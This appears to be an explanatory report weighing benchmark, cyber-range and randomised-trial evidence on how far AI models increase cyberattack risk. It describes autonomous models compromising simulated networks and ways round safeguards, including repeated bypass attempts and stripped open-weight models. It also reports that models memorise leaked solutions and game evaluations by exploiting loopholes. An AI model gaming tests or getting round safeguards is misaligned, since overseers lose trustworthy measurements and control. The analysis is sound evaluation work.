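# Security practitioners' doubts and benchmark results on AI-assisted cyberattacks: which evidence should guide threat assessments

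## What the two sides disagree about

At the end of 2026, well-informed people disagreed about how much artificial intelligence had increased the danger of cyberattacks. On 1 December, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Three weeks earlier, Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had told a conference in Dublin that the promise of AI making attackers better, faster and stronger was "marketing nonsense" (Coker, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can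 Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, 2026).

People who test models and people who defend networks do not divide neatly into opposing sides. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, all prominent figures in the security industry, said that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, respondents were deeply sceptical that AI systems could work on their own, yet 57% said that AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. Measurement is part of the problem because, according to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), there is no widely accepted framework for judging how well AI systems attack or defend.

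### The terms of the dispute

Much of the evidence for AI's ability comes from puzzles and simulations. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the solver proves a break-in by finding a hidden string of characters that only a successful break-in reveals. A cyber range, such as Zero Energy, is a simulated computer network on which testers can run a whole attack instead of a single puzzle.

Professionals also test real organisations. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a real organisation's systems. A red team is a group of professionals who imitate an attacker, with permission, to see whether the organisation's defences hold. (AI companies also speak of "red-teaming" a model, by which they mean trying to draw harmful behaviour out of it.)

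An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A chatbot can explain an error message to a hacker, who then decides what to try, whereas an agent runs the command, reads the error and tries something else itself. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters (the numbers set during training) are public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer cannot oversee attackers who run such a model on their own machines. They make this point in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science for which more than 30 countries provide expert advisers.

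Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with other available tools. The comparison matters because criminals already have plenty of other tools. Marcus Hutchins, the analyst who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that malware, ready-made access to company networks, and phishing campaigns, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, are all sold as services. An AI model that writes competent phishing emails may therefore give almost no uplift to a gang that already buys them cheaply, but a lot to a beginner who has no supplier.

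Threat assessments use all this evidence. They are official or corporate judgements of which attacks are likely, who is likely to carry them out and what effect they would have. For example, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) projects AI-enabled threats to 2028.

### From capability to harm

An AI model contributes to a harmful cyberattack only if it can do the hacking task, attackers can get the model and choose to use it, and their attack succeeds and causes damage. Evidence about one of these steps does not show whether the next will happen.

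Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, based their criticism of AI testing on this gap. They observed that many benchmark papers treat a completed task as direct evidence of risk, whereas a risk assessment also has to estimate how often people will misuse the ability and how much harm they will do. As a warning, they cited adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers have published thousands of papers on these since 2013, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which a criminal had used the mathematical version of the technique to do harm.

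Laboratory results most easily leave out whether attackers can get access to the capabilities tested. The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, which is the right way to find out what a model can do but doesn't show what a member of the public could get it to do. Attackers do have ways around safeguards. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC on two of them: "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

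According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, whether attackers use the AI capabilities available to them depends on whether those capabilities cut costs, increase scale, reduce the need for expertise or help evade defences. AI-written phishing emails seem to do all four, yet adoption looked low when they wrote. This may be because some scammers prefer clumsy messages. The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write them on purpose, since anyone who answers one is likely to be an easy victim. If so, studies of how fluently a model writes measured a quality that some scammers did not want.

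The links can be turned into arithmetic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from a given type of attack from four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Access and willingness to use AI mainly affect the number of attackers and attempts. Murray and colleagues treat the two separately because AI might draw new people into crime and might also let each existing criminal attack more often. Capability mainly affects the probability of success, which they break down by the steps of an attack. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so modest gains compound. If an attack needs five independent steps, raising each step's success rate from 80% to 90% raises the whole attack's success rate from about 33% to about 59%.

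The following example is illustrative, with invented round numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 60 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $60 million |

If AI doubles the number of attempted attacks and raises their success rate by half, break-ins rise from 20 a year to 60 and the harm triples, even though no attacker has done anything new. An investigator called to any of the 60 might find the same unpatched server or stolen password as before, and could truthfully report seeing nothing novel. An investigator who handles one break-in in twenty would go from one case a year to three, which is hard to tell from a run of bad luck. An analyst with the full count could also truthfully report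 that the risk has tripled. Novelty matters only if it changes one of the four quantities, for instance when a new kind of attack gets past defences that stopped the old kind.

The NCSC has taken a similar position. In the post that Martin describes, from November 2026, it reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It still saw "an uplift in capability", because the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise says that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it.

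The "without AI" column is supposed to describe the same year without the technology, which nobody can observe. If better criminal services would have raised attempts from 10 to 15 anyway, the baseline would be $30 million, and AI would account for $30 million of the $60 million, not $40 million. The expected loss is also an average. Twenty certain losses of $1 million and a 2% chance of a single $1 billion disaster both come to $20 million a year, though a government would prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues deal with this by modelling separate scenarios, each with its own kind of attacker, target and method, and by using ranges instead of single numbers.

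### What the sceptics claim

People who doubt that AI has changed much make several distinct claims, and someone can accept one without accepting the rest. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, for example, distrusts Anthropic but has a high opinion of the technology. In April 2026 he called the company's announcement of its model Claude Mythos Preview "very much a PR play". In the same post, according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026), he described AI systems as already "superhumanly good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

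Critics who call the tests unrealistic doubt that a model's ability to do a task in a test means that real attacks will succeed. Hutchins raises this objection to the AI Security Institute's earlier range, which Mythos Preview fully compromised in three of ten attempts. He notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable, ran no security products and had nobody defending it. He was writing in September, before the institute published its result on the better-protected Zero Energy. Researchers who study risk object more generally. Bengio and colleagues noted in February that most evaluations tested isolated skills, and that results from tests where the model could read a program's source code did not reliably carry over to targets whose code attackers cannot see.

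A different complaint, mostly from people who handle AI's output at work, is that the tools are unreliable in practice. Threat-intelligence analysts, who examine attackers' programs and emails, are the main source. Larson told her Dublin audience about malware that did something quite different from what its code comments described. She also described a fraud group whose phishing emails got worse after it started using AI, with subject lines that did not match the message and sometimes no message at all. Defenders have similar trouble with their own tools. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports a survey of 536 professionals by the training organisation SANS, in which 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Unreliability lowers the probability of success in the chain,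 but it does not by itself lower the number of attempts, and Larson grants that AI has increased attackers' speed and scale. If AI doubled the attempts in the example above but halved the success rate to 1%, the expected harm would stay at $20 million.

Hutchins also questions whether attackers would choose to use AI at all, because its unreliability makes it expensive. He puts the cost of each Mythos Preview attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per successful break-in once failures are included, and argues that a criminal could hire several people for that.

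The claim that companies exaggerate is about the sources of the evidence, so it applies to every link in the chain for which a company supplied the evidence. It is made against both AI developers and security vendors. Anthropic's chief executive warned of AI agents "taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said this was "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the attack would work or how it would escape the police. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports his remark and similar ones from other former officials and security researchers. Security vendors sell protection against the attacks they describe. Hutchins recalls the weeks of coverage that followed the discovery of PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that no criminal had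 ever deployed. Independent technologists and former officials tend to believe that companies exaggerate, but so do people inside the industry. Larson works for a vendor, and Palmer (2026), in *North Korean Hackers Love Grok and Other Lessons from CyberThreat 2026*, found the industry wary of overhyping AI at a large practitioners' conference in London that November.

Almost everyone, including the officials who give the loudest warnings, accepts that attacks use old methods. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said when presenting the agency's annual report in November that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Horne went on to predict a possible record rise in incidents, because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses at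 great scale. Hutchins also says the methods are old, and notes that automated attacks go back decades. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, and in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. But he and Larson conclude that the old defences still work. This claim is about the kind of attack and which protections will stop it, and it leaves all four quantities in the formula open.

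The remaining claim, that attack numbers have not risen, appeals to people who work from incident counts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that attacks had become faster and more numerous, but that AI's effect on their frequency remained unknown, partly because better detection also raises the counts. On 3 November, British officials said that the large number of newly discovered software flaws had brought no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, their agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

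## Benchmarks and simulated networks

Capability is the easiest link to test in the chain from an AI model to a harmful attack, because a laboratory can set a model the same task many times without hurting anyone. Testers use puzzles and simulated networks to estimate how likely the model is to succeed. These tests give no information about the other three quantities in the formula for expected harm.

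### Capture-the-flag benchmarks

The designer of a CTF task sets up a small computer system with a known weakness, such as a badly implemented cipher, and hides the flag behind it. The model receives a description of the task, the files that a human competitor would get and a set of tools, usually including a command line. It runs a command, reads the output and tries another, until it submits the correct flag or uses up its budget. Testers usually set that budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A program compares the submitted string with the flag, so nobody has to judge whether an attempt was good enough. A model that gets within one step of the flag scores the same as one that made no progress.

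Models do not behave the same way every time, so testers repeat each task and average the results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally ran each task ten times per model for the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Cybench, a benchmark that Stanford University researchers released in 2024, consists of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, and split the tasks into smaller parts to allow partial credit. Given the tasks whole, the models they tested solved only those that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving 93% of the tasks at the first attempt, according to Anthropic. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign that such tests are nearing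 their ceiling. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so that it can no longer separate them.

AISI relies less on public puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, by a member of its staff, says the institute committed early to automated tests partly because it often gets only a short time with a new model before release. It commissioned its own CTF tasks before it started adapting public ones. Its later suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from apprentice tasks, which require less than a year of experience, to expert tasks, which typically require more than ten.

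No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and gentic.news reported scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score differed by 4.4 points between the two reports, more than the 2.8 points separating the two models, so the comparison does not establish which was better.

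### Time horizons

A percentage score depends on the mix of tasks, so adding easy puzzles raises it even if the model hasn't changed. A time horizon instead uses human working time as the scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI applies it to hacking. Testers time human experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate how long it would take. They then run the model on every task and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

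The usual curve is logistic. It falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The following numbers are invented and describe a model that attempted five tasks of each length, with ten attempts per task.

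| Human expert's time | Successes in 50 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 47 | 94% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 39 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 27 | 54% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 9 | 18% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 6% | 6% |

The best-fitting curve has h at about 60 minutes and k at about 1, so the model's 50% horizon is about one hour. At the 80% horizon, (t / h)^k equals one quarter, so t is about 15 minutes. Comparing one laboratory's 50% figure with another's 80% figure could therefore lead to an error of a factor of four. Neither figure measures how long the model itself takes, which may be two minutes or two days.

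The fit needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* combines five sets of tasks for this purpose, from terminal commands that take under a minute to puzzles that take hours. If a better model succeeded in all 250 runs in the table, its horizon would clearly be longer than 16 hours, but 30 hours and 300 hours would fit the results almost equally well.

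In spring 2026, AISI's test suite had too few long tasks to measure Mythos Preview's time horizon precisely. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, which left a very wide margin of error on the upper side of its horizon. The method still gave a definite estimate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in the suite, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

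The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. If experts were twice as fast as estimated on every task, every horizon would halve, but the growth rate would stay the same. Errors only in the long tasks would matter more because they would change the growth rate, and AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. That the horizon is growing is much less doubtful than how fast. At 50% reliability, it rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and AISI has since shortened its estimate of the doubling time.

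### From puzzles to whole attacks

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when an attack requires them to put tasks in order, choose between possible next steps or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but tests that miss these failures would be more likely to overestimate it. An earlier benchmark cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a similar gap, with models scoring about 70% on security knowledge but only 20–40% on attacks with several steps.

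AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

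Because the success rates of the steps multiply, small differences in reliability matter even more over 32 steps than over five. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, a 90% success rate per step would let it complete all 32 in about 3% of attempts. That share would rise to 27% at 96% per step and 72% at 99%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

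Ten attempts is also a very small sample. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer version finished it in six. That rise could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would score exactly three out of ten about one time in six, and six about as often. Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial equipment, provided better evidence of improvement. In April Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, but the newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts. For GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, gentic.news reported two successes in ten attempts, while AISI later reported three.

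### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones planted an attack path for the model to find. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which has no planted path. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether models can discover an attack path for themselves in a company network where experts have reviewed the security design.

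*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) is the fullest press account. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems of user accounts for its corporate, management and research sections. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range has a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that blocks or flags malicious activity on individual machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems and gave them no further guidance.

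| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every attempt, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

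Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with making it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need. Twelve successes in a row do not prove perfect reliability either, since a model with a true success rate of 74% would achieve such a streak about 3% of the time. Even so, the result is far better than that of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts on an easier network in April.

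The costs weaken Hutchins's argument that AI is too expensive for criminals. His lower estimate for a successful break-in by Mythos Preview was $8,000, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on a harder network cost about $170 or less. That figure covers only model use, and a criminal would also have to find a target, get access to the model and make money from the break-in. Even so, the price of AI labour is no longer a strong reason to expect attackers to prefer people.

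The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Models that can do this would be more dangerous to a network where known methods fail than models that only repeat those methods.

The result also affected OpenAI's official rating of the models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the "Critical" rating, particularly on the second criterion. They are weaker evidence on the first because Zero Energy is a single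 simulated network.

Among the limits AISI lists is a fault in the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold in the network. Criminals can buy such access to real companies, so an attack from this position is realistic. However, the test cannot show how hard the models would have found it to break in from outside. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version of the range.

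The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a working company. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. Not all of these features make the target easier to attack, since a larger and messier network offers more ways in, although it also takes longer to navigate.

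The cyber safeguards that AISI switched off for the test are strong but incomplete. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user would try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one answer about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A long attack would also require the model to comply at many points, so a single answer would rarely be enough. Safeguards matter less for open-weight models because users can remove them, and these models trail the best closed models by only some months.

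### Why scores can be too high

Competitors in public CTF events often publish their solutions, and these can end up in a model's training data, in which case the model scores well partly from memory. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also saw agents look up published solutions while working.

Tests on new tasks give some idea of how much leaked data might raise scores. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about the published results. The model may have memorized some of the older flaws, but the recent ones may also have been harder, so the 61-point drop doesn't measure the effect of leaked data alone. Leaked data was much less likely to affect the Zero Energy results, because AISI was using a new range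 for the first time and the models had no internet access.

Models can also game a test, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it has become more common for them to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Planted flaws also raise scores, because they guarantee a route of a kind that the designers already understood. On a real network, an attacker may spend days without finding a usable weakness because none exists. This was a serious objection to every range result until recently, but Zero Energy and a case from a real shared computing system have weakened it. In that system, a misconfiguration that nobody had planted let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a chain of five steps. AISI reports that one model found the chain for less than £150 in tokens and that the whole project used less than £1,000. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain.

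### Why scores can be too low

A low token limit can make a capable model fail. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

AISI keeps the limit because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate their time horizons. The limit also lets AISI compare old and new models under the same conditions. But AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so a small fixed budget probably understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. On the ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

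Weak set-ups have a similar effect. A model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and helps it divide up a long job. AISI compared simple scaffolds with the best that outsiders had built for a software engineering test. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, though the gap has narrowed since. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a hacking study in which attackers with a fixed computing budget could improve an agent's performance by more than 40%. A laboratory with a few days and a standard scaffold is unlikely to match what a motivated group could achieve over several months.

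Most of these tests also run the model without human help, though a skilled person could steer it away from dead ends. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, and a model's solo score is a poor substitute for a measure of that uplift. A professional may save many hours by using a model that fails on its own, or may gain little from one that succeeds if they could have done the same work quickly themselves.

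The two kinds of error are unlikely to cancel out because they mostly affect different tests. Leaked answers mostly inflate scores on old public puzzles, so a high score on those is weak evidence of danger. Small budgets mostly depress new models' results on long tasks, so failing a long cyber range on a tight budget is weak evidence of safety. Zero Energy is more informative than either because it used a new private network and far larger budgets. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, which is fair for the simulated network but may not hold for a company with people watching its systems.

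### The missing defenders

Hutchins complained that nobody was defending The Last Ones. AISI had said much the same when it published the first results, adding that a model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. In April, AISI said its future work would include ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or tried to remove them.

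Zero Energy does not show that a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do lasting damage in a well-monitored company. A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had no reason to avoid detection, so the results also do not show how stealthy they could be if asked.

Despite this objection, the models did discover weaknesses in a reviewed network and combine them into a complete attack. The objection also matters less where nobody is monitoring the network. Many small organisations have no security staff at night, and the fastest run would have fitted easily between one working day and the next. AISI similarly concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network.

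Some evidence suggests that AI models are improving more slowly at getting past defences than at other skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Yet on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely and GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely. A range without defenders may therefore have captured a large gain in the skills it rewarded while missing the lack of progress in evasion, which an alert security team would test. Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, although it judged that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems.

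Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of defenders more directly in April 2026 by running an AI attacker against the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could change settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. The researchers tried placing one defender at a critical point in the network, placing one on every machine, and giving a single defender full control over all the machines.

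On one test platform, the attacker captured every flag on networks of six and thirty machines, but none on either with the most effective defence in place. In a military intelligence scenario, it went from controlling all 16 machines to none. The defenders did less well in a simulated business network, where they slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

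Defenders evidently make a large difference, so a score from an undefended range can't be applied to a defended one. But the test has weaknesses. Sessions on the first platform lasted 60 minutes, so complete prevention there meant holding out for an hour, much less time than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took. The defender had full control of every machine, whereas most security teams can't lock down a system that colleagues need for their work. The attacker predates the Astra models. Most of the authors work for a security company or for the firm that supplied the military and business scenarios, and both companies have an interest in showing that defended ranges are useful.

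Fast detection is of little use if the response is poor. In one of the failures, a smaller AI defender detected the attacker in the business network ten times faster than the leading model did, but it then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Tests with human defenders are still small. In September 2026, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* tested automated defenders against an attack tool called Lore and, for comparison, gave the same job to five people with experience analysing computer logs. These people could see only one monitoring dashboard and respond only by choosing from a fixed list of actions on a web form. The experiment tested the defenders, and Lore is not a frontier language model, so it provides little evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra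 would fare against a professional security team with its usual tools.

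## Randomised trials of AI assistance

Puzzles and ranges test what a model can do by itself. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who attack with AI to similar people who attack without it. Few such experiments exist for hacking. The main one found no clear benefit from the chatbots of 2025, but within months several of the same researchers had shown that an AI agent could solve every challenge in it.

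### What a control group adds

In a randomised controlled trial of AI assistance, researchers recruit one pool of people, randomly assign some of them to use AI, and set everyone the same tasks. The people without AI are the control group. Researchers compare two groups because someone who attacked the same network twice, once with AI and once without, would know it better the second time. Random assignment spreads talent, experience and patience roughly evenly between the groups, so if the AI group does better by more than luck can explain, the AI is the likely cause. If people chose their own group, the most skilled hackers might all choose AI, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

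Meta tested its Llama 3 model without a separate control group. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 62 employees first attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that half were experts in offensive security and half were technical staff without that expertise. Neither half improved significantly. But everyone used the model second, when they had already had some practice and may have been tired, so the test cannot separate the effects of practice and fatigue from the model's.

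The measured uplift also depends on what the control group may use. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. Some trials let the control group search the internet, while others gave it human experts or other software. Real criminals have other tools, so a trial that gave its control group none would overstate what AI adds.

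### RAND's trial

The AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. They worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half worked without AI, and the other half had access to AI tools, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

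RAND reports results for novices and for technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The hardest test for both groups was a set of three attack chains. In each chain, participants worked through a complete operation by answering a series of questions.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
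| Speed of finishers with AI, compared with finishers without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The gains in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant. The speed figures may also mislead because they cover only the people who finished, who were not a random subset of the participants. If AI helped several slow beginners finish just before the deadline, they would lower the AI group's average speed.

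Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, but did not make them better at every later step. In the formula for expected harm, this effect might mainly increase the number of attackers and attempts. That fits RAND's advice that companies keep patching known flaws and prepare for more persistent attackers.

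Half of the people with AI had a request refused at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, which is the right test of what a novice with an ordinary account could do in late 2025. It is weaker evidence of what someone could do with an open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed.

### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

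Researchers use a test of statistical significance to judge whether luck alone could plausibly explain a difference. By convention, a result passes if luck alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A result can fail because AI made no difference, or because the trial was too small to detect the difference AI made.

Dividing 157 people by AI access and again by skill tier would leave about 39 in each group if the tiers were equal in size. For illustration, suppose that 40 novices worked with AI and 40 without, and that 38% of the first group and 20% of the second finished the easiest chain. The gain is 18 points, and its standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves such an estimate, is:

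√(0.38 × 0.62 / 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 40) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −1.5 to 37.5 points. (If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true gain.)

The interval just includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But the best single estimate is still a gain of 18 points, and a true gain of 36 points would be as far from that estimate as no gain. An 18-point gain would matter a good deal for a threat assessment, because if novices' probability of success rose from 20% to 38% and nothing else changed, the expected harm from them would nearly double.

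If the true rates were 20% and 38%, a trial of this size, with 40 people per group, would give a significant result a little less than half the time. To detect the difference four times out of five, researchers would need nearly 100 people per group.

RAND's suggestion that novices gain more than technical people is even less certain, because it compares two uncertain gains. Suppose each group also had 40 technical participants, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 25%. The novices' gain would be 13 points larger, with an interval for the difference of about −14 to 40. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this "limited evidence", though they note that other studies have also found that AI helps the least skilled most.

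The results on the harder chains were clearer. If none of 40 novices with AI finished, the true completion rate was probably not much above 7%, because at that rate a group of 40 would produce no successes only about one time in eighteen. The chatbots of 2025 evidently did not enable most novices to carry out a difficult attack in the time allowed. However, the trial could not have detected a rise from one novice in a thousand to one in fifty, which would matter if many thousands of people were trying.

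Paskov and colleagues' interviewees caution that researchers cannot recruit real criminals for such trials, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. The interviewees also warn that researchers have to restrict participants to a few routes of attack to make the study manageable, and that finding no uplift on those routes does not rule it out on others.

### A biology trial with the same problem

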